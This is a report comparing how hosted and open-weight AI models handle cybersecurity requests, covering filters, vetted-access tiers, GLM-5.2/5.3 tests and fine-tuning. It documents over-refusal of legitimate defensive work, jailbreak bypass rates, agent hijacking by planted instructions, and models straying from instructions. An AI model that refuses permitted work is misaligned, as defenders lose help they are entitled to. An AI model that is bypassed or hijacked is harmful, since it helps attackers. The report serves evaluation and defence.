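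The other two hosted models complied more often but distinguished poorly between safer and riskier proofs of concept. Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer ones (93.0%) than the riskier ones (75.8%). GPT-5.6 Terra was appropriately stricter with the riskier ones, refusing 12.8% of them and 3.8% of the safer ones.

Filters outside the model accounted for 99.5% of the hosted models' refusals. This is a large change from 2024, when trained refusals seemed to be the main obstacle, though Campbell and colleagues did not separate them from filter blocks. The 99.5% figure doesn't show that the models would have agreed to help, because a model can't refuse a request that a filter has already blocked. Of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals, 863 were immediate blocks.

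Other blocks came late. Opus 4.8 had used about 247,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average before a filter stopped it. A team pays for those tokens and may have to start again with another model. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 26,500 tokens before a refusal, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, used only 262. Both GPT models refused every proof of concept and every exploit, but the newer one wastes less of the user's time.

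The rates come from one run per model and depend on the experts' judgement. Pairs of experts agreed on how to classify a proof of concept 82.4% of the time. The categories also favour some defenders over others, because the benchmark counts every refusal of an exploit as correct, even when a penetration tester has permission to use it.

### Who decides what is legitimate

That choice of categories can make legitimate requests seem to be almost never refused. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, tests refusals with its own benchmark, HackerBench. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, five current models refused between 0% and 1.1% of the benign tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused many safe requests in *CyberDualEval*, refused none of them. But HackerBench places dual-use requests among those a model should refuse. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of these dual-use requests,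 and SpaceXAI treats this low figure as a success. If a defender's ordinary work consisted of such requests, the model would refuse more than 90% of them.

General tests of over-refusal can mislead in the same way, because most harmless requests have nothing to do with security. Anthropic found that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model on benign requests, yet safeguards often interrupted its runs in *MobileCybench*. On security tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic widened the safety margin again for Fable 5.1 and warned that its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. But it exempted searching source code for vulnerabilities, the task Fable 5 had flagged for Ng's team.

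Small details, such as the target's address, can also decide whether a request looks legitimate. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, built 20 simple practice web pages with deliberate weaknesses. Most models attacked the pages competently when the address was on the local machine. When the same pages appeared under a real website's address, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time. Some refusals cited US computer-crime law and called the target a real production site.

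The pages were harmless, so these were over-refusals, but the addresses belonged to fields such as healthcare and the power grid, where a wrong guess could do serious damage. Jones and colleagues argue that an agent should check what is at an address before it decides.

### Does it help to explain who you are?

The finding that authorisation backfires has since had a better test. Saebo and colleagues took 50 of their tasks and put different introductions in front of them. The introductions presented the user as a student with a lab assignment, a member of the software's own security team, a penetration tester with written authorisation, or someone who openly said the task came from a benchmark. Because the tasks stayed the same, any consistent difference should come from the introduction.

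The introductions made little difference for GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus 5.5 accepted 39 of the 73 safe requests without an introduction, but only 27 to 37 with one, depending on the version. The student's introduction lowered the number most. Since each version ran only once, a drop of two could be chance, but a drop of twelve probably isn't. These results support Campbell and colleagues' finding for one current model, but suggest that it isn't a general rule.

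GPT-5.6 Terra, by contrast, refused fewer risky requests when they came with an introduction. It refused 42 of 77 without one and between 16 and 39 with one, while its treatment of safe requests stayed the same. Linder and colleagues had also found models that changed their answer when the stated purpose changed. Such a model would help an authorised penetration tester, but it would also help an intruder who claimed the same purpose.

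## How do developers decide which security requests to refuse, and what does vetted access change?

A developer can refuse a request based on its topic or wording, the purpose the user gives, or what the answer would let someone do. None of these shows who is asking. Vetted access, in which the developer checks users in advance, provides some of that information. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such schemes, and both changed their rules several times in 2026.

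### Topic, purpose and content

Rules about topics are the easiest to write. The developer names forbidden subjects, such as malware or exploits, and builds a filter to spot them. Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 work partly this way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit generation, penetration testing and scanning binaries (compiled programs without their source code) among the requests they may flag. Users can still scan source code for flaws. The distinction between binaries and source code is probably a rough test of ownership, since a program's owner usually has its source. But attackers can also read open-source code, and a company that wants to check a program it has bought may have only the binary.

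Broad topics also group together requests with very different risks. Linder and colleagues compare a request to make a script run whenever someone logs into Windows with a request to make software load whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, puts both in the same category, so a rule based on it would treat them alike. But many ordinary programs start with Windows, the task takes little skill, and antivirus software would probably notice a malicious script. The Cisco request is rarer among legitimate users and requires expert knowledge, and malware on such a device is harder to detect.

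Rules about purpose have a different problem because anyone can claim a good one. Honest users can't rely on an explanation either, since Campbell and colleagues found that saying the work was authorised made models somewhat more likely to refuse. A stated bad purpose is better evidence, because few people would invent one. Anthropic does not allow even the security professionals it has approved to make requests with stated malicious intent. This rule hinders defenders very little, but it stops only attackers careless enough to reveal their intent.

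Under a content-based rule, developers judge a request by what anyone could do with the answer, regardless of the stated purpose. Linder and colleagues published a framework for such rules in February 2026.

### Five properties of a request

The researchers had security experts write benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rate them. The experts then looked for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. They used these pairs to add or redefine properties until they could find no more obvious counterexamples, which left five properties.

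One example request in the paper is to scan a private Python codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious kinds of weakness in web applications. A developer might run this sort of check before every release.

| Property | What it measures | Rating for the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Minimal: it may reveal a flaw but not how to exploit it |
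| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Low, if a breach would affect one small system |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Apprentice level, or one to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve security | Moderate to significant: it covers many kinds of attack but fixes nothing |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | Quite common |

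Linder and colleagues give the first rating themselves, and they give the last rating for a nearly identical request that also asks for repairs. The other three ratings follow from their definitions. The risk rating is the least certain because it depends on what the code does. A flaw in a bank's payment system could cause far more harm than one in a club's booking page, and the model may lack information about which system the code belongs to.

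The framework uses these ratings to compare an answer's offensive risk with its defensive benefit. The risk depends on how much harm an attack could do and how much the answer raises its chance of success. An answer raises that chance more if it covers most of the work an attack requires or replaces rare expertise. The benefit depends on how much one answer helps a legitimate user and how many such users want it. Technical complexity counts toward both, because expert help also lets inexperienced defenders do more.

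A developer then sets thresholds. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit, so it should allow the scan. If the user also asks for an exploit for each flaw the scan finds, the contribution rises from minimal to meaningful. If the user then asks the model to search the internet for vulnerable targets and attack them, the contribution becomes "full or near-full automation". All three requests concern flaws in code and state no purpose, but a content-based policy can distinguish them.

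### Weaknesses of the framework

Experts don't always agree on the ratings. The paper's annotators disagreed, for example, on whether extracting data from a Windows password database takes an apprentice or a more experienced practitioner. They rated frequency largely from their own careers, so Linder and colleagues recommend using real traffic data instead. A developer would also need a classifier to rate millions of requests automatically, which the researchers did not build. Nobody has yet shown that a model or filter trained on the five properties would refuse fewer defenders or stop more attackers.

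The framework also doesn't settle where the thresholds should go. One sample request is to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about traffic to certain addresses. An administrator might do this to silence false alarms from a nightly backup, but a thief might do it to hide stolen data leaving the network. The most permissive of the three sample policies allows the request, and the other two refuse it. The strictest policy is also unclear, because the paper describes low risk and moderate benefit as enough for a request to be allowed, but one of its tables lists a request with exactly those ratings as refused.

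Attackers can also split a job into small requests that each contribute little. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, a largely AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where requests that look minor individually can supply decisive parts of an attack. They therefore call their framework necessary but not sufficient, and say developers also need to monitor whole conversations and accounts.

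The framework gives identical requests the same rating, so it can't distinguish an analyst from a malware writer. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users more permissive rules, which the two largest American developers now do.

### OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026), which describes an earlier version of the company's scheme, shows how access levels change an answer. In its example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 either set off a filter or declined and offered harmless alternatives, such as a version checker. With vetted access, GPT-5.5 built a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit for it, but declined to try the exploit on a live web address. Only the specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would do that.

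The current tiers date from August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes them:

- **Standard access** gives anyone GPT-5.6 Sol with system-level safeguards that screen security requests. OpenAI acknowledges that these can block legitimate defensive work.
- **Daybreak Blue** gives approved defenders the same model without those safeguards, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. The model's trained refusals remain.
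- **Daybreak Red** gives approved users specialised models for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. It launched with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further, both to improve its skills and to make it refuse less.

OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors their activity and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The key makes an account much harder to steal, which matters more when the account gives access to a model with fewer safeguards.

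OpenAI measured the difference between the tiers by counting how often each model responded to advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits.

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters added half a percentage point, and retraining the model added another 93 points. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, but in a set of 200, half a point would be one request.

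The test by Saebo and colleagues did not show what hosted models would do without their filters. In OpenAI's test, Sol still refused nearly everything without its filters, so on advanced requests the filters and the model's trained refusals largely block the same things. A security team that gets past only the filters gains almost nothing on those requests. It may gain much more on everyday defensive tasks, which trained refusals are less likely to block, but OpenAI published no comparison for those tasks.

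The test measures a model's willingness to comply, so a model could score 95% with exploits that don't work. It also doesn't measure harmful compliance, because it has no companion set of requests that the model should refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool that gets around the Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies. Both authorised testers and thieves need such tools.

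Sol still does some offensive work under Daybreak Blue, despite its 2.0% result in the completion test. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. Sol led with fewer tokens under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Sol evidently accepts some exploit work in a benchmark but refuses requests in the completion test, so the completion result depends heavily on which requests OpenAI chose.

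GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws in a code repository. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports, which were sometimes shorter and less detailed. It did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at judging how serious newly found flaws were. A team that mainly reviews its own code may be better off with the general model. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders.

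### OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI made its defaults stricter with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated at a critical level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safeguards), compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue.

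In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Staying in scope matters because a permissive model that strays beyond its assigned targets can do damage even when its user is honest. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* that access is restricted to authorised researchers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* currently makes every organisation with Red access eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but sets a further requirement for GPT-6 Cyber.

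### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to offer a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced that single level with three tiers, which now also cover Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development | Offensive testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
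| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants must provide stronger evidence for each higher tier. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a photo ID and describes the work. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access may need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. It must also run background checks and control which outside addresses its machines can reach. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

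From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer allow API keys, the stored passwords that programs use to reach a model. Anthropic also keeps approved users' data by default to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system to make it unusable) and mass data destruction. It also warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and filter blocks on permitted work.

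The two companies change different things for approved users. Approval for Mythos mainly removes filters, whereas approval for Daybreak Red gives the user a retrained model. The restricted Mythos and the public Fable are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company created the Fable line by adding safeguards that block or limit the model in risky areas. If Claude's trained refusals were as firm as Sol's, removing filters would not help much with advanced requests. Anthropic has not published the completion rates by tier that would settle whether it does.

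### Rerouting to a weaker model

Users without approval often get an answer from a different model instead of a refusal. When the filters flag a security request to Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, Anthropic's apps rerun it on the older Opus 4.8 by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the Fable models' safeguards "intentionally broad" and tells users to expect frequent switches when they ask about offensive techniques.

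The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a log full of attack code, like Hugging Face's, could trigger them even if the question about it was harmless.

After a switch, the app shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Even then, the app may switch again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

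Developers who use Claude through its API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the usual success code and a stop reason. A harness that checks only the code could record the blocked job as finished, which is the silent failure that Campbell and colleagues warned about.

Outside testers have found the rerouting harder to detect than Anthropic's description suggests. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI reported that professional evaluators of Fable 5 couldn't easily tell whether they were getting the full model or a less capable one under the same name.

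Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its filters wrongly block security requests more often than requests in some other categories. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, but only in biology, the development of leading language models, and attempts to copy Claude's reasoning, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. It does not charge for security requests blocked at that stage.

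### Who gets approved, and for what

The best argument for vetting is that it separates users whose requests look the same. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks make on customers. A bank confirms each customer's identity, works out what activity is normal for them, and watches riskier customers more closely. A known user who misuses a model also has more to lose than an anonymous one.

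Selective access can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this gave them time to fix flaws before similar models became widely available.

But a verified identity doesn't prove that a particular request is legitimate. Anthropic asks in-house red teams (employees who attack their own company's systems to test them) to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Their confirmation is a promise about future work, and a dishonest employee could still use the model to attack someone else's server. Monitoring may catch the misuse, but perhaps only after the model has helped.

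The checks also exclude honest people. An independent penetration tester can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not the tier for developing exploits, however experienced they are. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and considers an applicant's legal environment. OpenAI weighs, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That criterion probably favours a large security vendor over a hospital's two-person IT team, although the hospital may need the help more.

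Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these schemes make the AI companies a new centre of power, because the companies help decide which defenders get the most capable tools. The objection is serious because both companies also sell security products. Opening the models to everyone would remove that power but would also help attackers. An independent body could decide who qualifies, but the companies currently make most of these decisions themselves.

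By default, approval under Anthropic's programme covers only work on an organisation's own systems. An incident-response firm that wants to use Claude on a client's network needs a second approval, which takes about a week, and the client may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A firm that uses the model for clients without that approval can be removed from the programme. OpenAI is more flexible with large partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the companies that can build OpenAI's models into their products and use them in work with customers.

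### Vetting during an incident

Vetting may take too long to help during an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, when it cut off the intruder, it could have expected an answer by Wednesday, the day before it published its first findings. By October the target had grown to seven business days, and it is now back to two days for Defense Access.

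Approval may not give a team immediate access. On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator has to assign the access to a workspace that meets the security rules. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. A team that expects to need these models in an emergency should apply and test its access well beforehand. The test should include real attack logs, because approved users can still be blocked.

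Approved teams can still lose access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and an automated monitor could mistake a malware investigation for such activity. Vetted customers can also lose a model through no fault of their own, as happened when the export controls of June 2026 took away Mythos 5 along with Fable 5. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified in the report that led to the withdrawal. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

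## How do open-weight models differ in what they will do?

Several leading open-weight models of 2026 will do security work that hosted models block, but they refuse some requests. In a US government test, GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyze the attacker's log, refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-building tasks. Its successor, GLM-5.3, refuses direct requests to attack critical systems, but Anthropic got past its refusals in at least 64% of simulated tests. There is less evidence on the DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and gpt-oss models, and it is harder to compare.

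### What the developers intend

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These safeguards are meant to still let users fix bugs, teach cybersecurity and carry out authorised security testing. This stated aim is more permissive than Anthropic's policy, which reserves penetration testing for organisations it has approved. But GLM-5.3 has no better way than Claude to verify that a test is authorised.

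A team that self-hosts GLM-5.3 presumably gets only the trained refusals, while a team that uses Z.ai's own service may meet all three layers.

Z.ai also briefly limited GLM-5.3 to vetted users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and was worried enough by the result to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Only selected security partners could use the model during that time, but afterwards anyone could download it. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

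Z.ai defended this by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. That argument addresses one complaint about the American schemes, which probably favour large vendors. It is also convenient for Z.ai, which can offer wide availability when its American rivals don't.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse some requests, based on the company's safety policies, and everyone who downloads the model gets the same refusals. Approved users of OpenAI's hosted models, however, can get a more permissive version.

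### GLM-5.2 in the US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluates AI models for the US government. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and measured its refusals in two ways.

CAISI first sent 30 single requests about offensive work, such as developing exploits, sabotaging systems and evading common defences. Because many security tasks are dual-use, every request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still complied with only a small share of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

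The other test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, which gives a model a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, the patch that fixes it, and up to 300 turns to build an exploit. CAISI recorded how many messages each model completed before the model or its filters stopped the work, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

Ten tasks are a small sample. A model that refused one such task in five would still get through ten without a refusal about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). But each task gave GLM-5.2 many chances to stop. If it had an independent 1% chance of refusing at each turn, it would refuse at some point in 95% of 300-turn runs. Ten long tasks without a refusal are therefore stronger evidence than ten single answers.

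CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when nobody states a malicious purpose. This is probably right, but one test used single questions and the other used long tasks with tools, which could also explain the different results. A long task with an openly malicious purpose would have separated the two explanations. Anthropic's later work on GLM-5.3 comes close to such a test and supports CAISI's conclusion, because the newer model refused when the purpose was plain.

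GLM-5.2 will probably answer an analyst who asks how a program survives a restart, because the question states no malicious purpose. CAISI didn't test this directly. It had no set of legitimate requests, so its results don't include an over-refusal rate.

The American models in the same comparison ran with their filters on, as the public gets them, while the Chinese models ran without added filters, as a self-hosting team would get them. This is a fair comparison of what each user will experience, but it can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less strictly than Anthropic or OpenAI trained theirs.

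Strictness also varies by subject, so a team can't assume that a model that readily helps with exploits will be as permissive on other subjects. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's abilities and safeguards for Anthropic. They found that attackers could bypass the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They call GLM-5.3's safeguards lax and conclude that its release makes malicious actors significantly more capable, though they add that defenders can benefit too.

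*Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post by Vonk (2026), gives more detail on the design. Anthropic tried three methods of getting past the refusals and ran each one 50 times in a simulated world. GLM-5.3 complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of the runs with the three methods. It also built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview.

The 100% at the top of that range comes from a copy of the model whose weights Anthropic had altered. For the model Z.ai released, the range is 64% (32 of 50 runs) to 92% (46 of 50). With so few runs, the true rate behind the 64% could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. If all the runs used the same simulated world, they are also better evidence of how reliably the model complies in that setting than of what it would do in another.

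GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before any alteration, according to Vonk. These refusals work against people who don't try to get around them. Anthropic describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards", by which it means that a little effort is enough to bypass the refusals.

The comparison with Claude also needs care. According to Vonk, only the method behind the 64% figure can be tried on Claude through its API, and Claude refused. The other two methods require control over the model that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so for those the study compares open-weight release with hosted access, and a hosted model from Z.ai might have resisted equally well. Claude's filters were on when the first method was tried, so the result doesn't separate the effect of Claude's training from that of the filters.

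Anthropic also competes with Z.ai. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, points out that GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival to Claude and that Anthropic's post ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. He adds that Anthropic leaves out the two weeks Z.ai spent on safety work before releasing the weights. These are reasons to read "lax" and "meaningful" as a competitor's judgments, but they don't make the rates wrong, and anyone with enough hardware can download the model and check them.

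CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier. CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. On ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. CAISI's 61.1% is not comparable with Anthropic's 50 out of 410, because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits across all attempts.

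The Anthropic and CAISI assessments agree more closely than their tone suggests. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly level with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April. GLM-5.3 came out four months later, in August, which matches CAISI's estimate of the gap. But these figures all concern what the model can do, and the American models were tested with their safeguards switched off, so these figures don't help a team that wants to know which model will accept its requests.

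### DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and gpt-oss

The DeepSeek models have the best record of accepting security work. V4 Flash refused nothing in the runs by Kassianik and colleagues, and V4.1 Flash refused almost nothing in the test by Saebo and colleagues, even among the benchmark exploits that models were expected to refuse. The larger V4-Pro occasionally refused in AISI's tests, so a result for one DeepSeek model may not hold for another.

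CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also covers DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It charts their refusals without giving exact rates, but concludes that GLM-5.2 may be more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models tested.

The K2.6 result can't be assumed to apply to Kimi K2.5 or Kimi K3, because a developer can change a model's refusal training between versions. Ng's team used K3 with GLM-5.2 to finish the security review that two hosted models had abandoned. This suggests that K3 may accept such work, but it was one job on the team's own code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026) compares K3's success at building exploits with that of other models. Success rates are a poor substitute for refusal rates, because a model that fails may have refused the task or been unable to do it.

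Al Hasan and Biswas measured a low over-refusal rate for Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, but they tested an old, small version, so their result is weak evidence of how a current Qwen model handles malware. OpenAI's policies don't show how often its gpt-oss models refuse an honest analyst.

### Following instructions

A model that accepts a job may still do it badly, or do something else. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A penetration tester has to keep a model to the systems named in the contract, and a model that ignores instructions may go beyond them.

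The opposite fault, which security researchers call agent hijacking, is obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or document. An incident responder's model is exposed to this because it reads a lot of text that attackers wrote. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in a simulated office of emails, calendars and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 seemed to take longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but less time than the American ones. These results may not hold for GLM-5.3, given Irregular's findings, although ignoring a user is a different failure from obeying an attacker.

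### Why one model can seem strict and lax

The wording of the request probably matters most. With the same weights on the same servers, GLM-5.2 looks strict on CAISI's 30 malicious requests but completely permissive on the exploit tasks.

A model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the instructions an operator sets for the whole conversation. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 on maths tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that only told the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI didn't measure how such prompts affect refusals, but a system prompt that describes the user as a security team could plausibly have a larger effect there.

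A harness can also change what counts as a refusal. In a chat, a single refusal ends the request, but in a task of 300 turns, a model may decline one step, try another and finish the job. CAISI counted how many messages passed before the work stopped, so it could score such a run differently from testers who looked for markers or typical phrases of refusal.

The hosting company matters as well, partly because it may add filters. CAISI warns that its results might differ from those of tests run through Z.ai, DeepSeek or another host, especially on safeguards. Hosts also choose the precision at which they run a model. CAISI used a quantised version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve the same one, and checked it by reproducing Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics. That check shows the model had kept its ability, but doesn't establish whether it had kept its refusals.

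Hosts can run the same weights with different settings. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes three levels of reasoning effort, with the highest as the default. If a host chose the lowest to save money, the model would reason less about each request, which might make it more or less likely to refuse.

A model's name doesn't always make clear which model was tested. GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, is a separate, smaller model than GLM-5.3. It first became popular under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Anyone who recorded Ox Alpha's refusals at the time was testing a Z.ai model, perhaps without knowing it.

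Finally, models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may accept a request once and refuse the same request later. If a model refuses a task half the time, a tester who tries once is equally likely to judge it strict or permissive. A tester who tries three times and keeps the best result will see at least one acceptance 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) and may never notice the refusals. A security team's automated job that makes the request only once will still be refused half the time.

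### The measurements side by side

| Model | Date | Tester | Task | Refusal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | 30 openly malicious requests | Refused most, with and without jailbreaks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | 10 exploit-building tasks | Refused none |
| DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | July 2026 | CAISI | Malicious requests with jailbreaks | Appeared less robust than GLM-5.2 |
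| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues | Clearly harmful requests | Refused over 90% |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues | Simulated attacks, with attempts to bypass refusals | Complied in 64% and 92% of runs; altered copy, 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | AISI | Tests of cyber ability | Refused occasionally |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | July 2026 | Kassianik and colleagues | 210 runs of investigation and hacking challenges | Refused none |
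| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | November 2026 | Saebo and colleagues | 1,290 requests to analyse or exploit flaws | Refused at most 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Ng's team | Review of the team's own code | Review completed; no refusal count |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2026 | Al Hasan and Biswas | Benign prompts on sensitive subjects | Refused 0.8% |

Only the CAISI rows share a tester and a set-up, and even there the malicious requests and the exploit tasks measure different things. The GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 rows don't show whether Z.ai's refusals weakened between versions, because CAISI used public jailbreaks and Anthropic chose its own methods. The two DeepSeek Flash rows involve different versions, tasks and ways of counting. AISI's remark about V4-Pro doesn't include a rate, Ng's review is a single case, and the Qwen row isn't about security. The table has no figures for Kimi K2.5 or gpt-oss on security requests,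 so it can't be used to rank either against the rest.

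## How far does fine-tuning move a model's refusals?

Fine-tuning can remove almost all of a model's refusals, and even harmless training data can weaken them by accident. This accidental effect is less predictable than early studies suggested, since some recent models were about as safe after fine-tuning as before. Security tuning made models much easier to attack in one study, but Cisco's security-tuned models refuse more harmful requests than a general model of the same size. Removing refusals doesn't make a model more skilled, though it may reveal skill that the refusals had hidden.

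### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The training data came from public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, the kind a company might use to make a model more helpful. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

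| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
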